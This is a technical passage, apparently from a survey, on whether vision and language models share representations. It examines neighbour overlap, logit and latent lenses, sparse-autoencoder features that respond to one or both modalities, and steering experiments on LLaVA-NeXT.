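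Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement on a much larger scale. With the original 1,024 pairs, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama had an overlap of 0.135, meaning that their lists of ten neighbours shared 1.35 items on average. Chance would give 0.0098, or about 0.1 items. But in such a small collection, two models may share a neighbour just because nothing closer is available. With 15 million pairs, the overlap fell to 0.008. That is still far above chance for a pool that size, but many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates.

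Part of this fall comes from the change of scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that, with k fixed, an item's nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger pool. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items but only 0.00007% of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the pool, the overlap stayed stable. Scale can't be the whole explanation, though, because pairs of models from the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger pools. Vision and language models seem to agree on broad categories, such as which photographs show cars, but not on which two cars are most alike.

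Another test by Koepke and colleagues fits this account less well. Using ImageNet photographs with long captions, they ranked all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. For pairs from the whole collection, the correlation between a vision model and a language model was 51–58% of that between two vision models. The figure rose to 77–85% for pairs within the same class, where it should have fallen if agreement simply faded with finer detail.

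The link to model strength has also become less certain. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues recovered a trend with better captions in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026). Across 21 language models, the correlation between overlap and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 on the Wikipedia pairs and 0.66 on photographs with detailed human captions. The latter was still 0.59 when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality probably matters more than length. But they also used k = 10 and 1,024 pairs, so the trend is in coarse agreement.

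In the same study, the best combination of layers from a vision model and a language model had an overlap of 0.143 on the Wikipedia pairs, while two models of the same modality reached about 0.5. On two sets with better captions, separately trained models exceeded 0.3 and scored higher than CLIP. The axes of two separately trained networks are unrelated, so a high overlap between them can only mean that their codes can be partly aligned. If overlap measured how much two modalities share, we would expect CLIP to score higher, because it was trained on matching pairs.

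### Which content produces the agreement

To find out what two models agree about, which neighbour overlap doesn't show, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) edited the models' inputs in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*. They ran 1,000 photographs through DINOv2 and their captions through text-only language models, then fitted a linear map from one set of vectors to the other. They scored the map by the correlation between predicted and actual values on pairs left out of the fitting. The correlation was about 0 for shuffled pairs. For matched pairs, it was low in the early layers of both networks and peaked in the middle to late layers.

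In the main experiment, turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not notably lower the alignment score. Removing the background lowered it, and removing the foreground objects lowered it further. Scrambling the words caused the largest drop of any caption edit, but only when the map predicted language vectors from image vectors. He et al. conclude that alignment "collapses" when the meaning changes.

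That word is too strong for some of the results. When CKA replaced the linear map, removing the background made no significant difference. With three other families of language models, grey photographs did lower the score slightly, and every caption edit lowered it in both directions. Cut-out objects and scrambled sentences are also unusual inputs that a network may represent poorly, so a lower score could reflect that as well as the loss of shared meaning.

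As with the second row of the table, a good linear prediction is possible even when the two representations use completely different directions. The experiments with separately trained models help explain why LLaVA could work with a single matrix as its connector, since a linear map can carry much of the content across. They don't show whether a connector puts that content in the directions that already represent it in text or in others that text hardly uses.

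### How the logit lens works

To find out, researchers can compare image tokens with the language model's own vectors. A language model ends with an *unembedding matrix* O, which has one row for each item in its vocabulary. The model predicts the next word in three steps:

1. It takes the residual stream h at the current position after the last layer.
2. It computes the dot product of h with every row of O, which gives each vocabulary item a score, or *logit*.
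3. It applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are probabilities.

The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies steps 2 and 3 to the residual stream after an earlier layer. Suppose h = (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three items: "dog" with the row (1, 0), "car" with (0, 1) and "the" with (0.5, 0.5). The logits are 2, 1 and 1.5, and the probabilities are about 51%, 19% and 31%, so the lens decodes this activation as "dog". The same calculation works at an image token, even though the model never has to output a word for that patch.

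The lens can work despite a modality gap. In Case A from the discussion of t-SNE, a dog photograph is 5m + u, the word "dog" is −5m + u and the word "car" is −5m − u. If the two text vectors are rows of O, the photograph's logits are −24 for "dog" and −26 for "car". The offset contributes −25 to both, so "dog" still has the higher logit. If images encoded dogs along a perpendicular direction v, both logits would be −25 and the lens couldn't distinguish the two words. A correct reading is therefore evidence of a shared direction, which neighbour overlap and CKA can't provide.

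But the rows of O represent words the model is about to produce, which may differ from the content at the current position. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a picture of written text. At the image token that shows the word "couch", the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. A failed reading may therefore mean only that the activation doesn't yet resemble an output.

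### Captions, colours and the semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a language model's middle layers place inputs with similar meanings close together, including sentences in different languages, computer code, images and sounds. They also argue that representations in this shared space can partly be read as words in the model's main training language, usually English. The name comes from a neuroscience theory about a brain region that combines information from the different senses.

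For images, the researchers ran 1,000 photographs and their captions through LLaVA and Chameleon. At every layer, they compared matched with mismatched pairs, much as in the section on distances, but using cosine similarity. Both models scored above 0, the level expected by chance. Unlike a high CKA, this is evidence that images and text vary along some of the same directions. It doesn't show how many, since a single direction that separates indoor from outdoor scenes might be enough to produce a score above 0.

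Wu and colleagues then applied the logit lens to LLaVA's image tokens for plain red, green, blue and black images. The share of patches for which the correct colour was the top word peaked at slightly more than 20%, in the middle layers. Random guessing from the vocabulary of tens of thousands of items would almost never produce the right one. The sample of 2,304 patches equals only four images of 576 patches each, and patches from a plain image are hardly independent, so the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests.

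The prompt also asked about the colour before the image appeared, so the question may have pushed the image tokens' activations towards colour words in general. Wu and colleagues used the incorrect word "white" as a baseline, which helps rule out a general preference for colour words, but this baseline can't show whether the colours would be as readable without the question.

For ordinary photographs, they added up the probabilities that the lens assigned to the nouns in a caption. In both models, the total was higher for the matching caption than for an unrelated one. A stricter test checked whether the lens gave the label of the object in each patch a higher probability than a randomly chosen label. LLaVA clearly passed, but Chameleon beat the baseline at only one middle layer, and not by a statistically significant margin. Chameleon's single vocabulary for images and text evidently doesn't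 guarantee that its image tokens can be read as words.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, also used the logit lens to decode image tokens at later layers. Krojer and colleagues say such work has usually covered only a few models or checked the decoded words against a fixed list of objects. A fixed list makes success easier to measure, but it excludes colours, textures and parts of objects, which may make up most of a single patch.

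### Comparing image tokens with words in context

The logit lens still failed to produce the colour's name for about four in five patches of a plain colour. Either the image tokens contained little that text also encodes, or the rows of O were the wrong vectors to compare them with. Krojer and colleagues tested the second possibility by replacing the vocabulary with text vectors from inside the model.

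Their method, LatentLens, first runs about 3 million short descriptions of image regions through the language model. At eight layers, it stores the residual stream for up to 20 occurrences of each word piece, so the vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" reflects the tower and the gold as well as the word. LatentLens then finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to an image token and returns their words. For comparison, the researchers used the logit lens and an "embedding lens", which looks for the closest rows in the model's input table of word pieces.

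GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words fitted the patch. It accepted words for visible things, related ideas and things elsewhere in the image. It agreed with human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases. On average across 15 models, GPT-5 found 68% of image tokens readable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens.

These figures suggest that earlier work underestimated readability because of the lens it used, since the comparison kept the same image tokens and judge and changed only the reference vectors. The logit lens did worst in the early layers, where activations least resemble outputs. In models built on the language model OLMo, 60–80% of image tokens were readable with the logit lens near the final layer.

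Tuned Lens adds a learned correction to the logit lens at each layer. Krojer and colleagues tried it on four combinations of vision encoder and language model, and it helped in only one, raising readability from 7.1% to 8.9%. LatentLens reached 62% on the same combination. Tuned Lens learns to predict the model's final output, so, like the logit lens, it may miss what a patch contains.

The size of the improvement is harder to determine, because the judge also accepts some uninformative words. After only 100 training steps, when the connector had learned almost nothing, the judge still rated about 12% of tokens as readable with LatentLens. The researchers also trained a connector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image. The judge rated about 38% of that connector's tokens as readable, although the words were mostly generic, such as "upper", "background" and "outside".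 LatentLens may benefit from this more than the other lenses, because all its words come from descriptions of images. Giving the judge words decoded from a different photograph would provide a fairer chance level for each lens.

Readability also varies by model. Krojer and colleagues claim that most image tokens are readable in every model they studied, but they report averages of 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, about as low as the score for generic words after the top-or-bottom training. Bad lenses probably explain most of the low readability in smaller models, while the two larger ones may represent images in a less text-like way or need a better set of reference vectors.

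### What the connector has to learn

In nine of the 15 models, the language model and vision encoder were frozen and only the connector was trained. Image tokens were readable in all nine, including three that used DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without text. In one of the nine, replacing the three-layer connector with a single matrix barely changed the result, from 72.3% to 72.1%. A linear map was therefore enough to place much of that encoder's output near existing text vectors.

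Training on captions seems to determine where the connector places image content. The five words closest to the output of the connector trained to answer "top" or "bottom" were all different from those for the connector trained on captions. Even changing the random seed replaced about half of the five words, though usually with words of similar meaning.

A connector may also change which image patches are close to each other. A matrix that strengthens directions useful for captions and weakens others can reorder each patch's neighbours, as in the stretched code in the table. Measuring how much each patch's nearest neighbours overlap before and after the connector would detect this. A low overlap wouldn't prove that the connector had destroyed information, since a linear probe can still read a weakened direction.

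The measured similarity between image and text vectors also depends on which layers researchers compare. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens entering the language model were most similar to text vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than to text vectors at the input. In the frozen models, text tokens changed rapidly in the first few layers as the model incorporated context into them, while image tokens changed much less. A test that compares both modalities at the same early layer could therefore find little similarity, even though the matching text vectors appear a few layers later.

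An image token's nearest text vector can still be far from it. At layer 16, in two of the combinations, the cosine similarity between an image token and its nearest text vector clustered around 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. Even at 0.4, only 16% of the image token's squared length lies along that text vector. The rest could include other features that text shares, features found only in images, or the offset between the modalities, and a list of nearest words isn't enough to tell which.

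## Sparse autoencoders: features that respond to images, text or both

A list of nearest words leaves most of an image token unexplained. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the whole activation into parts, each with its own direction, without anyone having to name the concepts in advance. Researchers can then check whether each direction is active for images, text or both. In dual encoders, most directions are often active for only one modality. An SAE can produce this result even from a code that images and text share, so the result by itself isn't strong evidence of separate codes.

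### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE turns an activation h into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

z = S[E(h − b) + a]

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here E is a learned matrix, a and b are learned vectors, and S sets most entries to zero. In a *TopK* SAE, S keeps only the k largest entries. The result z is the *sparse code*. Each d is a learned direction, which serves as a candidate feature, and the full set of directions is the *dictionary*. Training adjusts all the learned parts to reduce the average of

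‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared error of the reconstruction. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as h has dimensions, but each activation may use only a few of them. A direction that stands for something common and recurring, such as dogs, therefore tends to lower the error more than one that mixes unrelated things.

This loss trains the SAE only to reconstruct each vector using few active features. It doesn't depend on which modality an activation came from or which photograph belongs to which caption.

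### Scoring a feature by modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues trained SAEs on the output vectors of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2 for *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025). The data were 600,000 vectors for photographs and captions from COCO, a standard collection. They gave each feature a *modality score*:

average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text).

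A score of 1 means the feature responds only to images, 0 means only to text, and ½ means equally to both. The scores were also weighted by each feature's average activation, called its *energy*, so that features the SAE hardly uses count for little.

Another version of the score uses the average squared activation. A feature with a constant activation of 0.6 on images and 0.2 on text scores 0.75 on the first version and 0.9 on the second, so scores from papers that use different versions aren't directly comparable.

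Both versions also depend on what captions mention. Suppose images and text share a "grass" feature that is equally strong whenever it is active, but 40% of photographs show grass and only 2% of captions mention it. The feature's score is 0.40/0.42, or about 0.95, which makes it look almost image-only even though images and text share it.

### Features that fire for one modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that feature scores clustered at 0 and 1 in all four models. Some features scored around ½, but almost all the energy was in features that responded to a single modality.

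They then tested whether these features simply encode modality by using each feature's direction as a linear classifier of images against text. Many of the highest-energy features separated the two perfectly, but a substantial number did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. The directions of these near-chance features are nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates the modalities, so the researchers infer that these features carry meaning common to images and text.

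A feature direction can be perpendicular to the modality direction without being shared by images and text. Images could encode "dog" along one direction and text along another, with both perpendicular to the modality direction and to each other. In a space of several hundred dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so near-perpendicularity is weak evidence of sharing.

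Their explanation of how such a direction can still fire for only one modality is more convincing. A feature has to score highly enough for S to keep it, and the other features it competes with differ between images and text. Suppose S keeps two entries, and "dog" scores 1 for both a photograph and its caption. If the photograph also scores 5 on a general image feature and 3 on "grass", S removes "dog" from its code. If only a general text feature scores higher than "dog" for the caption, S keeps "dog". The SAE's "dog" feature then fires only for text, even though the photograph and caption score equally along its direction.

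### The Bridge Score

To explain how a model matches photographs with captions if its features are split, Papadimitriou and colleagues looked at pairs of features. For an image feature i and a text feature j, the *Bridge Score* is

Bᵢⱼ = (average of zᵢ for the image × zⱼ for its caption) × (dᵢ·dⱼ).

The average is taken over matching pairs. A high score means that the two features tend to be active for the same photograph and caption and have similar directions. For example, an image feature for surfboards had strong bridges to a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

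Without the constant b, the sum of Bᵢⱼ over all pairs of features equals the average dot product between a reconstructed photograph and its reconstructed caption. The Bridge Score therefore shows which features produce the similarity that a dual encoder's training rewards.

The Bridge Score doesn't correct for features that are always active. Suppose one feature has an activation of 0.7 on every photograph, another has 0.7 on every caption, and the cosine between their directions is 0.2. Their Bridge Score is 0.098, though neither distinguishes a dog from a car. Two surfboard features with a cosine of 0.6 score only 0.0012 if they are active together in 1% of image-caption pairs, with activations of 0.5 and 0.4. Subtracting the product of the two features' average activations from the average product of their activations, before multiplying by the cosine, would remove this problem.

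### How a shared code gives a split dictionary

Case A from the t-SNE discussion shows what an SAE can do with a large offset. In that case, an image is 5m + cu and a text is −5m + cu, with c = ±1.

If the SAE can use only one feature at a time and b is zero, the best dictionary has four directions, proportional to 5m + u, 5m − u, −5m + u and −5m − u, which reconstruct every vector exactly. Their modality scores are all 0 or 1, so each feature responds only to images or only to text, even though the two modalities share the code completely.

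If the SAE can use two features per input, it can also reconstruct everything from m, −m, u and −u. The concept features u and −u then respond to both modalities, but their activation is only 1, while the offset features m and −m have an activation of 5, so single-modality features still account for 83% of the total activation. The earlier four-direction dictionary also has zero error, so the reconstruction loss doesn't favor either dictionary. Only subtracting each modality's mean before training settles the choice, because u and −u are then enough to reconstruct everything.

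Real dictionaries contain features like these. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, by Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, examined the highest-energy single-modality features in SAEs trained on six dual encoders. Within a modality, these features were near-duplicates, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, and nearly every vector of that modality activated exactly one of them. In effect, the SAEs had learned several slightly different versions of the offset.

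But the offset can't explain the whole split. Going by Liang and colleagues' cosines for CLIP, the mean vector accounts for only about half of the embeddings' squared length. The other half is variation between items, and Papadimitriou and colleagues found that single-modality features also account for most of that variation.

### The case that ordinary SAEs miss shared features

Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs overlook shared features because many dictionaries can rebuild the same vectors, and training needs some extra reason to pick the right one. Their reason is the *Iso-Energy assumption*: a concept that images and text share should have the same average squared activation in both,

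average of z² over images = average of z² over texts.

The grass example shows how this can fail, since that feature is shared but has far more energy in images.

They put the idea into practice by adding a term to the SAE's loss:

−β × average over matching pairs of (image code · caption code),

with both codes rescaled to length 1. The term is lowest when a photograph and its caption activate the same features in the same proportions. This demands more than Iso-Energy does, since two features could have equal energy in both modalities and never be active for the same pair.

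Their SAE chooses features by *matching pursuit*. It picks the direction with the largest dot product with h, subtracts the part of h along that direction, and repeats this on the remainder. In Case A, it could first remove the offset along m and then find the same remainder, cu, in both modalities. Costa, Fel and colleagues introduced this kind of SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). They report the same order on real dual encoders, with modality-specific content in the early steps and shared concepts in later ones.

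### Does the penalty create what it finds?

A loss term that rewards features common to images and text might produce them even if the model has none. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known features. Each vector combined 20 features, and the similarities between vectors resembled those in CLIP. The researchers matched learned features with true ones and averaged the cosine similarity between each pair's activation patterns. Perfect recovery would give an average of 1.

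| True features | Ordinary SAE | SAE with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both modalities | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Different directions in each modality | 0.83 | 0.81 |

When the concepts had nearly the same direction in both modalities, the ordinary SAE mostly failed to find them, and the penalty helped a lot. The bottom row is a control in which the correct dictionary was split. The penalty barely changed that result, so it didn't produce spurious shared features.

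This answers the objection well, but only for the conditions tested. The synthetic SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for CLIP, and the reconstructions were almost perfect. The control also used only one degree of similarity between the image and text directions of a concept. Even with the penalty, 0.52 is far from full recovery.

The penalty's effect also depends on its strength, β. On CLIP, the penalty had almost no effect when β was below 0.0001, but above 0.001 features appeared that were active for every input. These features are meaningless but make any two codes more similar, so too strong a penalty creates false shared features. Dhimoïla and colleagues chose the largest β that kept the explained variance within 0.05 of the ordinary SAE's, and they report no always-active features at that setting.

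### Which features carry the alignment

On the real encoders, they classed a feature as bimodal if its score, based on squared activations, lay between 0.05 and 0.95. This range is wide, since a feature can have up to 19 times as much energy in one modality as in the other and still count as bimodal. But they found that most scores were close to 0, ½ or 1, so the exact cut-off made little difference.

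They then divided the total Bridge Score into two parts, one from pairs with at least one bimodal feature and the other from pairs of single-modality features. The table shows the bimodal share of the total, calculated from the published ratio of the two parts. It also shows how many percentage points of *recall@1* the reconstructed vectors lost when the researchers deleted all single-modality features. Recall@1 is how often the best match for a photograph or caption among the candidates, here 256, is its true partner. "Ordinary" means a matching-pursuit SAE without the penalty.

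| Dual encoder | Bimodal share, ordinary | Bimodal share, with penalty | Recall lost, ordinary | Recall lost, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 25% | 81% | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 61% | 80% | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 80% | 94% | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 90% | 94% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP | 58% | 69% | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| SigLIP2 | 42% | 60% | 0.7 | −0.6 |

The penalty raised the bimodal share in every model. With SigLIP2, pairs of single-modality features still account for 40% of the Bridge Score, even though Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that bimodal features carry the "entire" alignment between images and text. The ratio rose more than tenfold only in CLIP ViT-B/32. In the other models it rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.9, although they write that it rose more than tenfold across models.

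The penalty itself also causes some of the rise, because it encourages a photograph and its caption to activate the same feature, and each such overlap adds to the bimodal part of the Bridge Score. The recall results are better evidence because the SAE was not trained on retrieval. They suggest that most of these encoders keep nearly everything needed for matching in features that respond to both modalities.

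### The claim of unharmed retrieval

Dhimoïla and colleagues also claim that removing single-modality features closes the modality gap "without harming performance". This is wrong for CLIP ViT-B/32, the smaller version of the original CLIP model, whose recall fell by 12.5 points in the main comparison. In a more detailed test, its recall fell from 88.2% to 76.0% on image-text pairs from LAION, the web collection used to train the SAE. On COCO, its recall fell from 53.4% to 43.0%, and the other five models lost between 3.0 and 5.5 points. Average accuracy on ImageNet classification rose slightly.

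All these figures are based on vectors reconstructed by the SAE, and reconstruction alone lowers performance considerably. CLIP ViT-B/32's recall on LAION falls from 97% with the original vectors to 88.2% with the reconstructed ones, and its accuracy on ImageNet falls from 60% to 35%. Some of an encoder's shared content might lie in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it would not show up in either the shares in the table or the deletion test.

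The evidence on the gap is stronger. For CLIP ViT-B/32 on LAION, deleting the single-modality features cut the distance between the image and text means from 0.72 to 0.04. It also roughly halved the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the image vectors would have to move to take the places of the text vectors, from 0.68 to 0.36. Subtracting the means left that distance at 0.69, so the two sets of vectors differ in shape as well as position. Recall after subtracting the means was 89.8%, slightly better than before. Subtracting the means is therefore the safer way to remove the offset, while deleting features also reduces the difference in shape but makes matching somewhat worse.

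The inputs that activate the features support a real distinction between bimodal, image-only and text-only features. Bimodal features tended to respond to colours, objects and actions in both modalities. Image-only features included some for badly cropped pictures and for covers and logos, while text-only features included some for strings of names. Caption writers have no reason to mention bad cropping, so text would be unlikely to activate that feature.

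Dhimoïla and colleagues also used the dictionary to edit searches. Adding the text vector for "is not red but blue" to the vector for a picture of a ruby should retrieve a picture of a sapphire, but it also adds the text offset. Adding only the text vector's bimodal features kept the result closer to real image vectors. However, retrieval improved by less than two points in every model on a test with fashion photographs.

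### Same concept, different directions

A penalty that encourages image and text to activate the same feature makes sense only if a concept has roughly the same direction in both. Lee, Kwon and colleagues tested this assumption in *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026). For CLIP and three other dual encoders, they trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors. They paired image and text features whose activations rose and fell together across matching photographs and captions, then measured the angle between the two directions in each pair.

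The image and text features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 but a cosine of only 0.58 (an angle of about 55 degrees). For policemen, the cosine was 0.50. Across all four models, features with higher correlations tended to have more similar directions, but even pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8 didn't cluster around a cosine of 1.

An SAE can therefore reduce its reconstruction error by splitting a concept into separate image and text features. A single "baseball" direction halfway between the image and text directions would miss 21% of the squared length of the baseball component in each modality, while two separate features would miss nothing. Lee, Kwon and colleagues prove that, when features are very sparse and the dictionary is large enough for every image and text direction, the reconstruction loss is lowest when each direction has its own feature. On their account, an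 alignment penalty hides a real difference between the modalities and makes reconstruction worse.

Some of the measured angle may come from the SAEs. Errors in estimating two directions lower the cosine between them, so even identical directions would give a cosine below 1. A fair baseline is the angle between matching features in two SAEs trained on the same modality from different random seeds. An image feature for baseball may also include grass and uniforms, which captions don't mention. In Dhimoïla and colleagues' results, too, the penalty had little effect on reconstruction error, which rose from 0.141 to 0.163 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and did not change for SigLIP2.

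A cosine of 0.58 is also far above the value near 0 expected for unrelated directions. If these angles are about right, dual encoders represent images and text in a partly shared code. A text probe for baseball would respond to images of baseball with a little over half its usual strength, which is often enough to detect the concept.

In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026), Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli prove that if matching vectors have a positive dot product and a completely split dictionary can rebuild them, another dictionary can rebuild them with overlapping codes for every matching pair and only one more active feature per vector. A split is therefore never the only possible description of such vectors. But the proof allows one extra feature for every image–text pair, and a feature that is active only for a single photograph and its caption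 doesn't represent a concept.

Their SAE gives each modality its own constant b, which can absorb the offset, and adds the penalty

√(z₁² + w₁²) + √(z₂² + w₂²) + …,

where z is the code of the image and w the code of the caption. If each has a single activation of 1, the penalty is 1.41 when they use the same feature and 2 when they use different ones. Together with a form of random masking during training, this gave more bimodal features and fewer features that were never active. Kaushik and colleagues also report better results on matching tasks across modalities, which a dictionary of invented overlaps would be unlikely to produce.

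### Text dictionaries applied to images

For adapter VLMs, researchers can avoid much of this dispute by training the SAE on text alone. If a feature then responds to images of the same concept it responds to in text, an alignment penalty or image data in the SAE's training can't have caused the match. This is the transfer test with SAE features instead of probes.

In an early example from 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet using only text, and found features that also responded to images. The best known was active for both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. These few striking examples show that some text directions carry the same content in images, but not how common such directions are.

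Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues ran a more systematic test in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025). They connected a CLIP vision encoder to the language model Gemma-2-2b-it by training a single matrix and keeping both networks frozen. Because the language model never adapted to images, SAEs that others had trained on Gemma's text activations could still be used on it. Rajaram and colleagues instead trained SAEs on LLaVA-NeXT's own activations. The resulting Gemma-based VLM was usable. It scored 72.6% accuracy on a test of whether objects are present in a picture, compared with 69.2% for the original LLaVA.

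Venhoff and colleagues ran the text SAEs on the image tokens at each layer and measured three things:

- how large the reconstruction error was
- what fraction of the dictionary was active
- whether the strongest features matched the picture.

For the last of these, they discarded features that were active too often, took the three strongest across all 256 image tokens, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the image. As a baseline, they described the same visual information in text.

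All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. From that layer on, the text dictionary could rebuild image tokens from a few features, and these features tended to describe the picture. Unlike in Wu and colleagues' test with plain colours, the image tokens came before the question, so the question can't have influenced them.

The result is good evidence that image tokens use some of the language model's text features in the middle-to-late layers. It does not show that image representations are "fully mapped" onto those features, because a whole picture counts as a success if even one of three features matches.

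The poor results in early layers are also ambiguous. Because the SAE learned its bias b from text, an offset between image and text tokens would raise the reconstruction error and activate the wrong features even if the content directions were the same. The layers may also be mismatched. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens entering a language model most resembled text vectors from its middle layers. An SAE trained on text at layer 2 would then be the wrong dictionary for image tokens at layer 2, while one trained at layer 10 might reconstruct them well. Applying each layer's SAE to image tokens from all the other layers would show whether the language model gradually translates the image tokens or whether they already resemble text vectors from later layers when they enter.

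### Why a split dictionary is weak evidence

The number of image-only and text-only features in an SAE's dictionary also depends on the data used to train the SAE, not just on the model under study. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on seven mixtures of data, from five images per text to five texts per image. The share of image features in the dictionary rose with the share of images in the data.

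The features an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. Five SAEs with 4,096 features each were trained on the same SigLIP2 vectors with different seeds, and the features of every two SAEs were paired as closely as possible. The average similarity between paired features was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 features with the most energy, which held about 99% of the total energy. These high-energy features also reappeared across the data mixtures.

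High-energy features reliably reappear across training runs, but they include the ones that an offset inflates most. Common content such as "red" or "two women" is also stable. Rarer and more specific concepts, such as yaks or Valentine's hearts, are mostly among the features that change from run to run, so the absence of a bimodal feature for one of them may result from the random seed.

Even when the CLIP model stays the same, the type and size of the SAE can change the answer as much as the alignment penalty does. In Dhimoïla and colleagues' comparison on CLIP ViT-B/32, removing the single-modality features lowered recall by 5 points for a plain TopK SAE and 12 points for the SAE with the penalty, although the plain SAE rebuilt the vectors less accurately. With a BatchTopK SAE, the kind Papadimitriou and colleagues used, bimodal features accounted for 49% of the Bridge Score. That share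 was 73% with a dictionary eight times larger and 50 active features allowed instead of 20, the same as with the penalty at that size.

Even a feature that never fires on one modality may have a direction that works in both. In Case A's split dictionary, the image-only "dog" feature points along 5m + u. Its score for every text is far below zero, so it never fires on text, but the score is still higher for the word "dog" than for "car". This is another threshold failure, which researchers can avoid by looking at the scores before S sets them to zero.

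## Interventions: steering, patching and swapping between modalities

A direction can classify images and text correctly without influencing the model's output. To test whether later layers use a direction, researchers change activations while the model runs and observe how its output changes. The results so far conflict. In one model, adding vectors made from text to image tokens worked no better than adding random ones. In other models, vectors and activations from text changed the answers to questions about pictures.

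### What an intervention tests

*Steering* adds a vector s to the activations at chosen token positions in one layer:

h′ = h + αs,

where α sets the strength. *Ablation* removes information, for example by setting an activation to zero or replacing it with an average. *Activation patching* runs the model on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. If copying an activation from a run on a dog photograph into a run on a car photograph changes the answer from "car" to "dog", then the activation carried the difference and later layers used it. A linear probe can only establish that the information was there.

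Successful steering with a text vector shows how later layers respond to image tokens, but not whether images and text encode the concept along the same direction. In Case B from the t-SNE discussion, images encode a concept along u and text encodes it along a perpendicular direction v. If later layers respond to (u + v)·h, adding v to the image tokens changes the answer even though no photograph moves an activation along v. This could easily happen in an adapter VLM because the same weights process every position, so layers that learned to respond to "red" in text may also respond to that direction at an image token. A probe trained on text and tested on images can test whether photographs vary along the text direction.

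A failed steering attempt is also ambiguous, because the vector may be too weak, added at the wrong layer, or added at positions that later layers no longer use. A vector that is too strong garbles the output, so researchers also score fluency and compare the results with those of random vectors of the same length.

### Steering LLaVA-NeXT with vectors from images and from text

Rajaram and colleagues applied probes, steering, ablation and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to one model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. They averaged the residual stream over all image tokens and trained linear probes on the result to identify the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The probes were about as accurate as classifiers trained on the outputs of well-known vision encoders, so object classes remain linearly readable inside the language model.

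To test whether the model uses this information, they chose 50 random pairs of classes, each with an original and a target class. For each pair, they subtracted the average activation for images of the original class from the average for the target class. They added the difference at every image token of a picture from the original class and asked the model questions about the picture. GPT-4o-mini scored how far each answer had moved towards the target class and how coherent it was, and human raters largely agreed with its scores.

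The vectors changed the model's descriptions in sensible ways. Given a photograph of a live chicken and a vector for "pizza", the model described a roast chicken at medium strength and a sliced pizza at high strength. Given hay bales on a farm and the pizza vector, it described a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. The directions therefore have a causal effect on what the model describes, at least for coarse object classes.

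Steering worked best in the early layers. To see why, Rajaram and colleagues set the residual stream to zero at all image tokens, one layer at a time. Doing this in the early layers ruined the descriptions, but after layer 12 (of 32) it had almost no effect on their coherence. They conclude that the model has moved the image's content into text tokens by then.

That is plausible, but coherence scores can't establish it. The human raters who checked the scores chose the more grammatical of two answers, so a fluent description of the wrong picture would have scored well. The weaker steering in later layers is separate evidence for the conclusion. A direct test would measure whether the descriptions were still correct after the ablation.

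The researchers then tried to steer image tokens with vectors made from text, in two ways:

- the difference between the two class names' rows in the unembedding matrix, which the logit lens uses to decode activations into words
- the difference between the residual streams that the class names produce when the model reads them as text.

Neither did better than random vectors, and both did far worse than the vectors from images. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that image tokens come to resemble text only in later layers, when the model no longer uses them to write a caption. If so, a text vector fails in early layers because image tokens use different directions there, and in late layers because changing the image tokens no longer affects the caption.

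### What supports "quite disjoint"

The study's abstract describes the representations of the two modalities as "quite disjoint", though increasingly shared in deeper layers. Besides the failed text vectors, the evidence comes from SAEs that the researchers trained on a mixture of image and text tokens at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. Raters gave one description of the images that activated a feature and another of the texts that activated it. If the two descriptions matched, the feature counted as multimodal. The share of multimodal features rose from layer to layer.

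The SAEs did capture some image content. About 20 features reproduced most of a steering vector's effect. When the researchers activated a water feature at every image token of a picture of a cannon on dry land, the model described a moat filled with water.

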